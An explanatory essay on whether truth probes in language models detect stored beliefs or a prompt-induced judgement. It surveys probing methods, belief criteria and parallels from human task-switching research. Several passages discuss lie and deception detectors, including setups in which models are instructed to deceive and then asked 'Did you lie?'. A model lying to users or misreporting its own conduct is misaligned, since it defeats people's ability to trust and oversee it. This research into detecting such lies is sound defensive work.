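# Do truth probes read a model's beliefs or the evaluative stance a prompt induces?

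## What truth probes are and why their meaning is disputed

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement in a language model's input or output is true. Its only input is the numbers the model computes internally while processing the statement, and it learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with true statements and which with false ones. Researchers began building such probes for language models in 2022 and 2023, partly hoping to catch cases where a model produces a falsehood despite having the correct information. The probes are often very accurate on simple statements, but it is much less clear what they measure.

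In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave four small open-weight models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" in two forms. The bare form contains only the sentence. The question form places it between "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". In both forms, a probe can learn to separate true city sentences from false ones. But the question form also asks the model to judge the sentence, so the activity that a probe picks up there may reflect something the model acquired in training and carries regardless of the prompt, or a verdict it forms because the prompt calls for one. The two probes may not read the same thing, and for simple city facts they point in nearly unrelated directions through much of the network.

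### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. The activations in most of this research come from the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations.

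Building a probe requires choosing a token and a layer. Researchers usually choose the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Paris" therefore cannot draw on "France" later in the sentence, but the activation at the full stop can draw on both. The choice of layer is less settled. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models and got their best results at the 20th layer in one and the 16th in the other. A later reproduction, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), also found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the end. Azaria and Mitchell had expected a similar pattern, since the last layer mainly helps predict the next token and the early layers mainly process low-level features of the input.

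A probe trained on a poorly chosen layer can mislead even when its results look excellent. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative sentences about cities and got near-perfect results from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, placing the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" above true negated sentences. A plausible explanation is what Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call "close association". Paris and France are associated whether or not the sentence contains a "not".

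This is why researchers test a probe on held-out material. Poulis and colleagues trained on 70% of the sentences in each set and tested on the other 30%. Azaria and Mitchell made the test harder by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. Marks and Tegmark also changed the kind of sentence, training probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and applying them to Spanish–English translations. Accuracy on the translations exceeded 95% in the two larger LLaMA-2 models.

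Two measures recur in what follows. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete inversion. Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two probes align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks statements.

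### Two ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation by its position along a single direction, the truth direction. The most common way to find that direction is logistic regression. If h is an activation and μ the average activation in the training set, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The alternative needs no such optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

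θ = μ(true) − μ(false), and p(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ))

The two methods can disagree on the same data, as a toy example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0). Suppose also that the fame of the city leaves a trace, (1, 1) for Paris and (−1, −1) for Dortmund. Four statements then have these activations, which already average to zero:

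| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France (true) | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| The city of Dortmund is in Germany (true) | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Egypt (false) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| The city of Dortmund is in Peru (false) | (−2, −1) | −4 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This vector points exactly along the truth direction, but it gives one true and one false statement the same score, so its AUROC is only 0.875. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the truth direction (a cosine of 0.71) but cancels out fame and separates the statements perfectly. With w = (1, −1), it gives each true statement a probability of 0.73 and each false one 0.27.

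Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression and offer a correction that keeps both virtues, at least on data like the training data: multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class. (In the toy example that variation lies on a single line and the matrix has no inverse. A little noise in every direction repairs this, and the corrected direction comes out close to (1, −1).)

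They also tested which probe directions affect the model's output. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false translation statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city sentences scored 0.77 and the logistic direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

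A low cosine between probes trained under different prompts is weak evidence by itself that the prompt has changed what the model represents, because two methods can find different directions in identical activations. A prompt can also change a probe's classifications without changing the underlying difference between true and false statements. If putting a question before each sentence added (3, 3) to all four activations above, every score along (2, 0) would rise by 6. A cut-off at zero would then classify all four statements as true, giving 50% accuracy, but the AUROC would stay at 0.875 because the ranking would be the same.

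### What the training prompts already ask

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception. All eight were linear, and they differed most in their training data, which includes the prompt around each statement. Most of the prompts go back to papers from 2022 and 2023, and their formats are still in use. The accuracy figures in those papers are weak evidence about current systems, because they come from older models such as OPT, T5 and LLaMA-2.

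The least demanding prompt format is a bare statement. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, fed each one to a model alone, and trained a small non-linear network on the activations. On topics absent from training, it averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA-2-7b. Because these topics were held out, they concluded that the classifier must extract the model's "internal belief". They expected a model to have one because prediction requires it. The sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, whereas "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of other planets. A model that predicts text well should therefore distinguish the two statements without being asked whether they are true.

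When OPT-6.7b was given a few labelled examples and asked to mark a new statement true or false, it averaged only about 54% accuracy. It also tended to favour "true" regardless of the statement, so the low score may mean that the model was poor at the task, rather than that the probe detects something other than the model's answer to a question.

Marks and Tegmark say they used bare statements because they did not want the models "primed" to consider truth value. But they did prompt for a judgement at two points. To choose which activations to probe, they followed each statement with "This statement is:" and a label, and looked for activations that swayed the label. They used the same format in their intervention experiment. This makes the intervention result more interesting, because a direction learned from bare statements changed the model's answer when the prompt required one. Some of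 the effect may come from likelihood. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings scored 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the direction from city sentences, and truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the translation statements. But likelihood cannot fully explain the results, because probes trained on that nonfactual text classified statements worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are the less probable ones.

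The idea that leaving out instructions isolates stored knowledge is still current. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, adapts Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to multiple-choice questions and omits additional prompting "in order to isolate representation-level signals of parametric knowledge". The input is only a question followed by one of four answers, but it is not entirely free of instructions, because a question is already a request.

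The same holds for Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, who gave the model each question twice, once with each possible answer. One completion of the pair is correct and the other incorrect, but those words never appear. The model might receive a film review, the question whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and then "positive" in one copy and "negative" in the other. No labels enter the training. The probe assigns the two copies probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

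[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the right-hand term penalises leaving both near 0.5. The loss is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

Burns and colleagues hoped to find what a model knows independently of what it says, and they found some evidence that this is possible. When they added a prefix of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed intact. (A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may only reflect unfamiliar input.) But they also wrote that the method requires a model that can evaluate the truth of the input and "actively" does so. They added that it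 is unclear when this condition holds, which leaves room for the dispute over what truth probes measure.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) deliberately prompt the model to evaluate truthfulness. Their template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". By default they take the activation at the final token, where the model is about to supply a rating. They warn that a striking stimulus alone may not produce a striking response. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the corresponding template from a task about the happiness of scenarios, but they report no such comparison for truth.

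Token position matters a lot in this format. In one test, Zou and colleagues added a user's guess at the rating, chosen at random. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at the final token. At a token inside the word "truthfulness", a few tokens earlier, it fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. The guess seems to affect accuracy more at the final token, just before the answer, although in the 70-billion-parameter model accuracy fell by similar amounts at both positions.

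Their other format, meant to capture honesty, assigns a role. The user's turn reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same with "a dishonest person", and the assistant's turn contains a statement. Every statement in the set is true and only the instruction differs between the two classes, so a probe could reach the reported accuracy of over 90% without any information about whether the statement is true. Its training therefore gives no reason to think it reads the model's beliefs, though it may still be useful for detecting lies.

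A more recent format asks the model to assess its own conduct. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving (2026) instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, let it answer a question about the location of a city, and then ask "Did you lie?" The probe uses the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No". The idea is that a lie may be easier to detect when the model has to evaluate what it has just done. This is the most openly evaluative of these formats, and it adds a complication because the model may also lie when it answers "Did you lie?"

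### Two readings of the same probe

On one reading, a truth probe detects a stored belief, meaning a lasting disposition, acquired in training, to treat a statement as true across prompts and uses. The prompt can make this belief easier or harder to detect, but it doesn't create it. On the other reading, the probe detects an evaluative stance, a processing state in which the prompt has led the model to judge whether a statement is correct. The model still needs knowledge to make that judgment, but the probe detects the judgment itself, and a different prompt could produce a different one or none.

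The early experiments partly support both readings. Directions found from bare statements on some topics transfer to bare statements on others and can change the model's later answers, which favours stored belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds support for that reading. It reports that a probe trained on raw text still ranked true statements above false ones when they arrived in chat format, with AUROC scores of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But a chat format alone does not ask for a judgement, so this check leaves open the harder case of prompts that do. Support for the stance reading comes from the condition that Burns and colleagues attached to their method, the need that Zou and colleagues saw for a template, and the misaligned directions in the Paris example.

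A given probe could also track something other than belief or evaluative stance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

The two interpretations are compatible, and a mixture seems at least as likely as either pure case. In an invented example, the first of two numbers in an activation carries stored truth, and the second carries a verdict that appears only on request. With a bare prompt, true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). With a question, they sit at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A difference-of-means probe has direction (2, 0) for the bare prompt and (2, 4) for the question, a cosine similarity of only 0.45. Yet each probe, applied unchanged to the other condition, still ranks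 every true statement above every false one. If the instructions call for the wrong answer, the verdict flips and the statements move to (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The bare-prompt probe keeps its AUROC of 1, but the question probe scores true statements at −6 and false ones at 6, so its AUROC drops to 0. Two probes can therefore agree on every ordinary test while one depends mainly on what the model has stored and the other mainly on what the prompt requests.

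## What a probe must show before it can be said to read a belief

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. She would say so if someone woke her and asked, and she would suspect a misprint if a map showed Paris in Italy. Belief in this sense is a standing disposition, and a language model might have stored beliefs in this sense. A judgement is an event that happens when she considers a sentence and accepts or rejects it. It may express a belief she already had or produce a new view. For example, few people have a standing opinion on whether Dortmund is larger than Essen, but most will give an answer if asked.

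A probe can extract information about truth from a model without reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are reliably wrong. The forecaster predicts prices well by reversing every tip, while the uncle believes his own tips and goes on buying the wrong shares. A truth probe is in the forecaster's position, because training rewards it for matching the labels by whatever route works. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model treats that information as marking truth, or uses it at all.

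Some writers doubt that a language model could have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow which, and that it contains knowledge much as an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make any. A model may likewise track truth because this helps it predict text, as Azaria and Mitchell expected, but whether it does is an empirical question.

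Models' behaviour offers some evidence that they have beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find a matching internal representation. Capable models do fairly well by this standard. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict responses to new prompts, which worked better in more capable models. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, found that larger models also gave more consistent answers when questioned about their beliefs. These results don't show that a probe reads a model's beliefs, because a model could have stable beliefs while the probe reads something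 else from its activations.

### The argument from accuracy

The usual case for treating a probe's output as a belief has four steps:

1. A probe trained on some topics separates true statements from false ones on other topics.
2. The best explanation is that the model represents whether a statement is true.
3. The model uses this representation to decide what to write.
4. A representation of truth that guides behaviour in this way is a belief.

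Azaria and Mitchell went almost directly from the first step to the conclusion, and even the first step fails on easy cases. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt their probe for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the three layers they tried, accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts but 37–41% on negated ones. When they added the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. A probe that had found a general representation of truth should classify simple negations more accurately than this.

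The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann used it to train probes on statements paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. About half of the plain statements and half of the negated ones were true, but the last-layer probe gave the plain ones an average score of 0.968 and the negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect negation.

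Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reply to part of this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained a new probe on negated statements instead of reusing an old one. With Llama 3.1 8B, a non-linear probe then separated true from false about as well as it had on the original statements. They conclude that the earlier probes were at fault, not the model's representations.

Their reply depends on the difference between a frozen probe and a refitted one. Researchers train a frozen probe under one condition and apply it unchanged to others, which tests whether a particular direction keeps its meaning. They train a refitted probe separately in each condition, which tests only whether some direction there separates true from false. Success after refitting therefore supports the claim that the model has the information, but not the claim that the original probe was reading it.

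### Why accuracy does not single out truth

A probe that works on new topics and on negations may still succeed by detecting a property that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by scientists. Better data can rule out some of these. For example, including common misconceptions helps separate truth from popularity. But to separate truth from scientific acceptance, a researcher would need many statements that scientists reject but that can be confidently labeled true, and nobody can supply such a dataset.

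Burns and colleagues avoid labels by asking for logical consistency instead, but consistency does not single out truth either. Let P(x) mean that people commonly believe x. For any probability function,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

because the second expression is the negation of the first. A probe could therefore score plain sentences by "true and commonly believed", score their negations by "false or not commonly believed", and satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly. That would be a strange thing to read from a negated sentence, but the probes that detected negation met the same requirement with something stranger.

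The resulting scores also don't measure how confident the model is. A probe that gives the two members of a pair 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the extremes even where the model is close to undecided.

Researchers have also supported the second step by pointing to cases where a probe is right and the model's own answer is wrong. These cases suggest that the model represents the truth but says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, and found that most had duller explanations. These are the results for GPT-J:

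| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (claims written by crowdworkers) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, which earlier work had likened to deception, were common only on CREAK. On the other datasets, at least one of the two usually had low confidence. The gain from averaging on SciQ also shows that the answers contained information the probe missed.

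Even the CREAK result may reflect the prompt more than hidden knowledge. The model's answers were at chance, but Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template in each experiment and thought a better one would probably change the pattern. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on many examples and the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

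### Four conditions, and what a change of prompt does to them

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a degree, and they argue that no single one is enough. They look inside the model because behavioural evidence is limited (a model cannot collect on a bet, for instance) and researchers can inspect and alter every activation.

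**Accuracy** requires the decoded values to be mostly right on matters the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Changing the prompt does little to undermine accuracy, since a probe refitted for each prompt can be accurate under all of them even if it reads something different each time. Accuracy is also the wrong target where the model is mistaken. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads its beliefs should score that claim as true, but using correct labels trains the probe to score it as false.

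**Coherence** requires the decoded beliefs to roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Hase and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, had already tested models' outputs for some of these properties, including whether a model that accepts a claim also accepts what follows from it. Herrmann and Levinstein apply the condition only to sentences, but it extends naturally to the prompts around them. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about Paris changes neither its meaning nor the evidence for it, so if the score changes a great deal, the probe is probably not reading only a stored belief.

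Some prompts, however, ought to change the score, because they contain evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily in response to a prompt, and they leave open what rules such changes should follow. The standard Bayesian rule gives a rough guide. After learning E, an agent's new probability for x should be its old probability for x given E:

P₁(x) = P₀(x | E)

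If E has no bearing on x, the right-hand side equals P₀(x), and the score should stay where it was.

It is hard to decide which prompts count as evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, including what the prompt leaves out, and that economists face the same problem when human subjects take the wording of a question as a hint. In a harder case, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. They suspect that the plain assertion changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a probe whose score changed with that prompt would be working correctly. Premises and earlier turns of a conversation can also shift truth scores.

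**Uniformity** requires a single decoding scheme to work across subjects. If the truth direction flips between cities and plants, that counts as two schemes. The definition concerns topics, but its purpose is to let researchers read beliefs in situations the probe was not trained on, which include new prompts as well as new topics. In this wider sense, the nearly unrelated directions that Poulis and colleagues found for bare and questioned city sentences count against uniformity. They do not rule it out, because Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as pragmatic and relative to the available methods. For example, truth becomes easier to decode at later layers as sentences grow more complex, but a method that could predict which layer to use would still count as uniform. So would a method that could predict how the direction changes with the prompt.

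**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation the way an agent relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model should recommend the umbrella. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the advice should get worse.

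The use condition is the most revealing one for the dispute over stance because nobody in this example asks the model to judge the sentence about umbrellas. A verdict that the model forms only on request cannot guide its advice when nobody has requested one. Herrmann and Levinstein's main evidence for use is Marks and Tegmark's intervention, but the prompt in that experiment asked for a label, so the result is little evidence of what a truth direction does under other prompts.

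As a remedy, Levinstein and Herrmann proposed in 2023 using prompts that put more pressure on the model to track truth, such as "I want you to think hard about the following sentence", hoping to make its representation of truth easier to find. If a probe became more accurate after such a prompt, both the stored-belief reading and the stance reading could still explain the improvement.

### How stable the signal is

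Haller and colleagues tested whether truth stays decodable when the wording of a statement changes and its content does not. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They refitted the probes for each version and compared AUROC with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

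PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B began at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a non-linear one. These slopes can be compared with each other but do not translate directly into lost AUROC. Showing the model six examples and then asking it whether the statement was true gave a steeper slope, −0.64. So for this model at least, asking for a judgement did not recover the performance the probes lost as perplexity rose.

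Haller and colleagues' conclusion that the model's knowledge is itself brittle seems too strong. The model may fail to connect a garbled sentence with knowledge that remains intact, just as a person who cannot make out a garbled sentence about Paris still believes that Paris is in France. This explanation fits the translations less well, because they lowered AUROC without raising perplexity, although machine-translation errors could account for some of the loss. Either way, a low probe score, or one close to the cut-off, may reflect the wording rather than a lack of belief.

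The Llama results also show a difference between a probe and a requested judgement. Larger models' answers were slightly more robust to rewording, but the non-linear probe degraded most sharply in the 70-billion-parameter model, with a slope of −1.53. Perhaps large models, when asked, can work out a verdict that is hard to find in their activations for the bare statement. Alternatively, the probe may have overfitted because larger models have longer activation vectors.

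A different kind of instability arises when the model has no belief to read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map settles that this is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no view. A probe with only two classes must still put the sentence somewhere, and if it returns 0.5, nobody can tell whether the model is uncertain or the probe is poor. They therefore define three states, where K is the model's knowledge and ζ and ξ are thresholds:

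- true, if P(x | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(¬x | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both probabilities fall short

To test this, the researchers wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including invented ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and ran them through 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even though the probes could abstain. The researchers' probe, sAwMIL, examines every token and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. It classified statements better and carried over better to new topics. Its true and false directions were not opposites, since the pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis.

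Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models encode a third signal, separate from truth and falsehood. The evidence for a separate signal is good, but its meaning is less certain. All the "neither" statements contain invented names, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words rather than the absence of a belief. They acknowledge that natural examples of ignorance would be a better test. They also list the equation P(x | K) = 1 − P(¬x | K) as a flawed assumption, although Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition requires it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because with both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.5 counts as "neither" and still satisfies the equation. A model can be coherent about truth even if its activations do not place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one line.

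Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same probe and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They kept the activations fixed and changed the labels. A baseline probe learned to separate true statements from everything else. When they retrained it with the invented statements counted as true, its classification changed for 4.8% of genuinely true statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines and 40.6% of those about word definitions. When they counted the fictional statements as true instead, only 1% to 9% changed.

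The reason appears to be that activations for invented statements lie close to those for both true and false ones, while activations for fiction lie much further away. A boundary that groups invented statements with true ones but still excludes false ones therefore has to rotate, and for word definitions the new direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. The activations themselves never changed, so no belief changed either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a truth direction depends on what the researcher contrasts with truth than that the models represent truth poorly, which is how Dies and colleagues read it. City statements, which are widely used in this field, are an unusually favourable case.

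Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether a model uses a truth direction, without asking it for a verdict. They cut a statement off before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the final token's activation forwards or backwards along the direction. They measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. Suppose the forward push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.3, while the same pushes change that of the random ending by +0.1 and −0.1. The effect specific to the correct ending is then (0.5 + 0.3) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6.

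Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scaled these effects and pooled them across all models and topics, obtaining 0.439 for sAwMIL's truth direction and 0.155 for the difference of means. An earlier probe called TTPD scored 0.411, although it had classified statements less well and transferred poorly to new topics. A direction can therefore affect what a model writes even if it transfers poorly to new topics. The pooled measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it shows that a direction affects correct and random endings differently, but not that pushing towards "true" favours the correct one. Still, the model was only completing a sentence, so the effect cannot depend on the prompt asking for a verdict. This is modest evidence that some truth directions reflect something the model stores. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not vary the instructions, so we don't know whether the same directions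 would have the same effect when a prompt asks for a judgement.

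## Task sets, and whether people judge truth without being asked

Psychologists face a similar problem with people. Someone who knows that Paris is in France may or may not register that "Paris is in Egypt" is false while checking the sentence for spelling mistakes. Experiments on whether people judge truth without being asked have given conflicting results, and much of the disagreement is about task sets. A task set is the configuration of attention, rules and responses that prepares a person for a task, such as checking spelling or judging truth.

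### One stimulus, two tasks

The same word can call for different responses under different task sets. Van Dessel, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020), in *The Instructed Task-Switch Evaluation Effect*, had people classify nouns with two keys. In one task, Y meant "animal" and B meant "object". In the other, Y meant "smaller than a basketball" and B meant "larger". Under these rules some words need the same key in both tasks and others don't:

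| Word | Key in the animal task | Key in the size task |
|---|---|---|
| MOUSE | Y | Y |
| CHAIR | B | B |
| COW | Y | B |
| SOAP | B | Y |

Experiments of this kind usually find two effects. People respond more slowly when the task has just changed than when it repeats, and the difference in average response time (RT) is the switch cost:

switch cost = RT(switch) − RT(repeat)

People also tend to be slower on words like COW than on words like MOUSE, because the rule for the other task suggests the wrong key.

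Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed participants pairs of characters such as "G7". Participants classified the digit as odd or even on two trials, then the letter as a consonant or vowel on the next two, and so on. They always knew which task was coming, but they were still slower on the first trial after each change. A longer pause before the stimulus reduced this slowdown, but some of it remained even when they had more than a second to prepare. They were also slower when the irrelevant character was assigned to the other key. In his 2003 review *Task Switching*, Monsell attributed the slowdown after a switch both to the time needed to set up the new task and to interference from the old one. A task set can therefore affect responses after people have switched to another task.

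Van Dessel and colleagues cite several studies in which people showed response conflict from rules they had read but never applied. One explanation is that people translate instructions into a "task model", a set of rules in a form ready for action, before the first trial. Task sets are therefore a natural comparison for prompts, which also work by instruction alone. But instructions don't reproduce every effect of practice. When 62 people were told that one nonsense word would signal a change of task and another a repeat, they rated the two words as about equally pleasant. Another 187 people, who had already practised switching with a different pair of words, gave the new "switch" word an average pleasantness rating of 4.36 and the new "repeat" word 5.16.

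### Does understanding a sentence include checking it?

There are three main views of what happens when someone reads a false sentence. Gilbert (1991), following Spinoza, proposed that understanding a statement means accepting it at first, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. Gilbert attributed to Descartes the view that a reader understands a statement without taking a position, then decides later whether it is true. *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) defends a third view, that checking is a routine part of understanding. Readers use what they already know to picture the situation a sentence describes, so they should notice if the sentence conflicts with that knowledge.

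Gilbert's evidence came from experiments in which people learned statements labeled true or false. When a second task distracted them, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Richter and colleagues object that the statements were about invented things, such as an imaginary animal called a "glark", so people could tell which were false only from the labels. Their own first two experiments used statements on which people had relevant beliefs, and people rejected the false ones efficiently even under extra mental load.

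Those experiments do not show that people check truth when the task gives them no reason to. Richter and colleagues tested this with what they call an epistemic Stroop task, named after the experiment in which people name the colour of a word's ink and are slow when the word RED appears in blue. Participants read a sentence one word at a time and decided whether its last word was spelled correctly. The right answer was "correct" for both "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible", but people were slower to give it after false sentences like the second. A further experiment also found that true sentences interfered with negative responses. Because truth had no bearing on the task, Richter and colleagues concluded that people reject false information automatically.

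Later experiments often replace the spelling decision with something simpler. After the sentence, the word "true" or "false" appears, and the participant presses the matching key, whatever the sentence claimed. These invented average response times show how to measure the effect:

| | "true" appears | "false" appears |
|---|---|---|
| After a true sentence | 600 ms | 650 ms |
| After a false sentence | 660 ms | 630 ms |

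The compatibility effect is the average time when the sentence and the word disagree, minus the average when they agree:

(650 + 660)/2 − (600 + 630)/2 = 40 ms

If false sentences slowed every response by another 30 ms, both averages would rise by 15 ms and the effect would still be 40 ms. The measure therefore separates a pull towards "true" or "false" from a general slowing.

### A truth effect that depends on the task

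In *Validating the truth of propositions*, Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013) raised two objections to the spelling experiments. The first was that deciding between "correct" and "wrong" may itself put people in an evaluative frame of mind. If so, the task prompted the truth judgements that had seemed spontaneous.

The other objection was that the sentences contained no negations. In plain sentences, the false ones are usually also the ones whose words fit together badly, but adding "not" separates the two:

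| Sentence | Truth | Do the main words fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Yes |
| A robin is a truck | False | No |
| A robin is not a truck | True | No |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Yes |

An experiment that uses only the first two sentences cannot show whether people react to truth or to how well "robin" and "truck" fit together. Truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences have the same weakness, which is one reason many of them failed on negations.

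The N400 is a negative voltage, measured at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word, that grows when the word fits its context poorly. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues in which "truck" produced a larger N400 than a fitting word whether or not the sentence contained "not", even though participants had to judge whether the sentences were true.

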